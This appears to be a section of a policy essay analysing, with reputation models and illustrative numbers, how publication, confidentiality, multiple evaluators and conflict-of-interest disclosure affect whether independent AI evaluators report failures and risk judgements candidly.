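Bourjade and Jullien assume that experts can hide evidence but not invent it. Reproducible failures fit this assumption because a developer has a strong reason to rerun a test that makes its model look bad, and would soon expose an invented failure. The developer doesn't have the same reason to recheck a clean result.

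The fit is worse for clean results, because a test that finds nothing does not prove that a model is safe. Suppose half of all models have a certain flaw, and half of all evaluators are good. Good evaluators find the flaw in 80% of the models that have it, and weaker ones find it in 40%. Finding the flaw raises the probability that an evaluator is good from 0.50 to 0.67, as in the drug trial. A clean report lowers it only to 0.43, instead of 0.25, because the model may not have the flaw. An evaluator who hides a flaw therefore ends up with a reputation 0.24 lower than one who reports it, instead of 0.42 lower. If flaws are always discovered after release, the difference is 0.42 again.

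Restricted access weakens the incentive in the same way. If every model had the flaw, but in half of all cases developers denied the access needed to find it and readers didn't know which, the penalty for hiding it would again be only 0.24. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reports distinguish what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess, to stop developers from gaming assessments by withholding information. By inference, the rule would also make evaluators more candid, because readers could no longer mistake a hidden finding for a lack of access.

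People may never learn whether a judgement about risk was right. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a disaster this year at 1% and another at 5%. If readers at first think the two are equally likely to be right, a year without a disaster moves the odds only to 51 to 49 in favour of the 1% estimate. Readers will then judge the evaluators mainly by how plausible they sound, much as the public judges the committees in Visser and Swank's model.

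A general warning can also go untested, because if it leads a developer to hold back a model, nobody learns whether it was right. This matters less when an evaluator reports a specific failure, because the developer's repair confirms it. Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it, according to Charnock and colleagues. Developers may often go ahead despite a warning, though, since the Belfer Center study found no documented response to most of the significant risks that outsiders reported.

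Most people presumably expect any particular release to pass without a catastrophe. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model would then predict reassuring public judgements, even from evaluators with private doubts. But the market for evaluators includes developers, donors, governments and other researchers, who may start from different beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and company staff share social networks and schools of thought, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". An evaluator in such a circle may want to agree with its peers more than with the wider public.

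In Morris's model, experts also fear looking biased. Readers who suspect AI evaluators of protecting their hosts will hold a reassuring verdict against them, and readers who suspect them of alarmism will hold a warning against them. If both suspicions are common, their effects partly cancel, but an evaluator may still prefer a verdict in the middle.

Finally, the developer often decides who gets the next contract. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

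Bourjade and Jullien's model implies that newcomers gain most from a finding, so a right to approve their reports would weaken the incentive where it is strongest. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. That would protect trade secrets, but it could make an evaluator more dependent on a single client.

### A failure and a suspicion

Suppose an evaluator has found a reproducible failure in a new model and also suspects that the model is dangerous in ways the evaluator couldn't test. Readers assess the evaluator's testing and judgement separately, and a reputation for being good at either is worth 1.

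Publishing the failure raises the evaluator's reputation by 0.42, because the flaw would otherwise come to light after release. Publishing the suspicion lowers its reputation by 0.12, just as the scientist's reputation suffers from reporting a bad impression of a drug that everyone thinks is 90% likely to be safe. The evaluator also cares about the public, and values getting the failure fixed at 0.05 and getting the suspicion acted on at 0.10. If the developer learns that the evaluator reported anything adverse, the evaluator loses future work worth 0.30.

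The table compares publication with a confidential report to a regulator. The figures are the evaluator's gain or loss relative to saying nothing.

| The evaluator reports | Published under its name | Confidential, developer finds out | Confidential, developer does not find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure only | +0.17 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| The suspicion only | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Both | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

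An evaluator whose report is public discloses the failure but not the suspicion. If the report is confidential but the developer finds out who the source is, the evaluator does best to report neither. It reports both only if the regulator can hide the source from the developer. That may be impossible with a single evaluator, because the developer will know who found the failure as soon as the regulator orders a repair.

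The evaluator could also publish the failure and report the suspicion to the regulator in confidence. This split is worth 0.27 to the evaluator, more than any option in the table. Publishing the failure already loses it the developer's work, so it loses nothing more if the developer also learns of the suspicion. The split would be less attractive if the developer punished each criticism separately.

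These numbers are only illustrative, and an evaluator can easily leave out even the failure when its report will be published. If nobody else would discover the flaw, publishing it would gain the evaluator only 0.24 in reputation, slightly less than the value of the work it would lose, so it would do better to stay silent.

### Who should see what

Publishing the evaluator's name and report works best for failures that others can reproduce. In Bourjade and Jullien's model, publication helps if the credit for a finding outweighs the work the evaluator may lose, and if readers notice clean reports as well as alarming ones. The British and American evidence on naming audit partners is mixed. Readers usually know an AI evaluator's name already, so most of any benefit would have to come from publishing its findings.

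METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome opinions. But METR takes no money from AI companies, so it probably had less to lose than a firm that depends on their fees.

Publication also does less to encourage candour if the developer can influence the text. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of the Reuters story, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident. The researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same. Readers can still recognise a reproducible failure after such edits, but the edits can alter a judgement about risk, which depends largely on emphasis.

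Confidential reports are suitable for doubtful judgements. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, secrecy is better when most people already expect good news and the expert has no private interest in the outcome. The Federal Reserve transcripts give this some support, since newcomers asked fewer questions in policy debates once they expected the transcripts to be published. The auditors in Gujarat reported truthfully without publicity, but the experiment also changed how they were paid and checked.

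The effect of keeping a report confidential depends heavily on who receives it. A regulator that chooses and pays evaluators can protect them from the developer, but a developer's board is less able to because its company decides on the next contract. In the drug trials compared earlier, secrecy did not help when the company commissioned the trial.

A board may also fail to ask for a report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so. Charnock and colleagues propose raising serious concerns first with a senior employee responsible for safety, then with an oversight body such as the board and, in exceptional cases, with the government.

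Prat's model supports delaying publication if people will learn during the delay whether the evaluator was right. A specific flaw may be confirmed within months, but a judgement about catastrophic risk may stay unsettled for years. Even the Federal Reserve's five-year delay did not stop newcomers from becoming more guarded. A delay also does not protect evaluators from a developer that reads the report immediately.

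Long delays make reports less useful, too. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding applies only to the version of the system the evaluator tested, and developers replace their models often. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least once a quarter.

Exit clauses let a developer block the findings while the public learns only the purpose and dates of the review. Grossman's reasoning suggests that readers should then suspect bad news, because they know the developer has a report it could publish. The inference is weaker if developers also block reports to protect trade secrets.

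### More than one evaluator

Hiring several evaluators can make each more candid, provided they examine the same things and sign their own findings. In Bourjade and Jullien's model, an expert gains less by hiding a finding if a colleague may report it anyway. None of the field studies described earlier tests this directly. The closest evidence comes from Gujarat, where repeat measurements were only one part of the reform.

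In November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its internal models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that their terms differ. Apollo will spend four months at the company, but OpenAI can withhold information for security or technical reasons and will choose the staff Apollo speaks to. OpenAI must approve in advance which models and documents Transluce sees and which researchers it speaks to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

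Evaluators with such different access may not check one another much. In the earlier example of two scientists, a finding that one hid had a 40% chance of staying hidden. If a second evaluator can examine only a quarter of what the first examines, that chance rises to 85%. If the first evaluator knows which quarter that is, it can hide anything else without fearing that the second will expose it. Evaluators who share the same assumptions may also overlook the same problems.

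If evaluators have no stake in the decision and care only about looking accurate, a joint report can bring out doubts that they would not publish separately, as in the model by Catonini and colleagues. Private discussion may also help, since participants in the Zurich experiment were more open with their partners when outsiders couldn't read the conversation.

For reproducible failures, a joint report that doesn't say who found what has the opposite effect, because the evaluators share the credit. Evaluators could avoid this by signing their findings separately and issuing one joint judgement about the overall risk.

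That would conflict with part of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which calls for evaluators to be able to make their disagreements public. Readers learn more when disagreements are published, but evaluators may be less willing to voice doubts that readers can trace to them. The models suggest this reluctance is a greater concern when the question is a matter of opinion and the public already leans strongly one way.

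### Naming evaluators' conflicts of interest

The Forum's AEF-1 standard includes questions for evaluators about their conflicts of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory. In Lukyanov and Salakhov's model, however, a disclosed conflict partly excuses a convenient report that proves wrong, which is a reason for caution about disclosure.

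Publishing only the number of evaluators who lean each way would not solve this for a small group. According to the formula, publishing that count with four evaluators, as at OpenAI, gives them about 70% of the incentive for candour that secrecy does. It gives a stronger incentive than secrecy only with ten or more evaluators.

However, conflicts of interest can rarely be kept secret in a small field where people tend to know who has worked where. If readers already know about a conflict, disclosing it gives the evaluator no new excuse. The model also assumes that panel members are equally likely to lean either way, but readers may expect most evaluators chosen by a developer to favour that developer.

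Readers also need to know about evaluators' conflicts of interest to interpret a report. In Lukyanov and Salakhov's model, knowing how many members have conflicts is as useful to readers as knowing which ones do. But every member in that model answers the same question, while OpenAI's four evaluators have different tasks. If one of them had a commercial tie to the company, a reader who knew only that one such tie existed could not tell which conclusions to doubt. For this kind of work, the case for naming the evaluators who have conflicts seems stronger than the case against it.

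Mother Jones reports that Goodfire's task at OpenAI includes correcting unwanted behaviour and improving alignment, so Goodfire will help to improve models as well as assess them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell such services to the companies they evaluate. A reader would want to know whether OpenAI pays Goodfire for this help, which a count of conflicts would not show.

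Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and in the coin-jar experiment by Cain and colleagues, disclosure left clients worse off. Reducing what evaluators can lose is therefore a more direct solution. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund. Its administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, regardless of their findings. The researchers compare the current system with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

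Such a fund would help most with confidential reports. In the example of the failure and the suspicion, an evaluator that no longer risked losing 0.30 would report both in confidence, even if the developer found out. It still would not publish the suspicion, because the damage to its reputation (0.12) would exceed the value it places on getting the suspicion acted on (0.10). Even with independent funding, it would still be important to choose carefully what to publish.

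### Secrecy and publication for other reasons

Developers also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to candour. They worry about the security risks described earlier and about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Charnock and colleagues add that a court could demand sensitive documents once a developer has shared them.

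These are better reasons for hiding details than for hiding results. The expert in Bourjade and Jullien's model gets full credit even if the market doesn't know what he found, so an evaluator could announce that it had reproduced three failures and withhold the method until the developer had fixed them. The developer and a regulator would still need to check the data.

An independent reviewer can also check what a developer has removed from a report. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and its published review covers both the redactions and the argument. Readers still can't check the redactions themselves, but they can rely on METR's opinion as well as Anthropic's.

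Publication can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make evaluators more candid. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that the many parties affected by a vulnerability need a better way to hear about it. Another developer's model may have the same flaw, and a hospital or bank may be about to buy the affected model.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that public audits encourage companies to improve because failing one can damage their reputation. But publication may also make evaluators less candid, since the more a published failure hurts a company, the more reason it has to avoid hiring the evaluator again.

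Kalkar and colleagues propose several versions of each report to serve these different purposes. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would get the full report, as would a regulator or court when the company had to correct something. Standards bodies and policy makers would get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations, and the public would get a statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limits. The combined findings could help other developers avoid the same mistakes, but they wouldn't improve the evaluators' reputations because they are anonymous. To reward candour as well, the public statement has to name the evaluator and include whether the evaluator found a failure.
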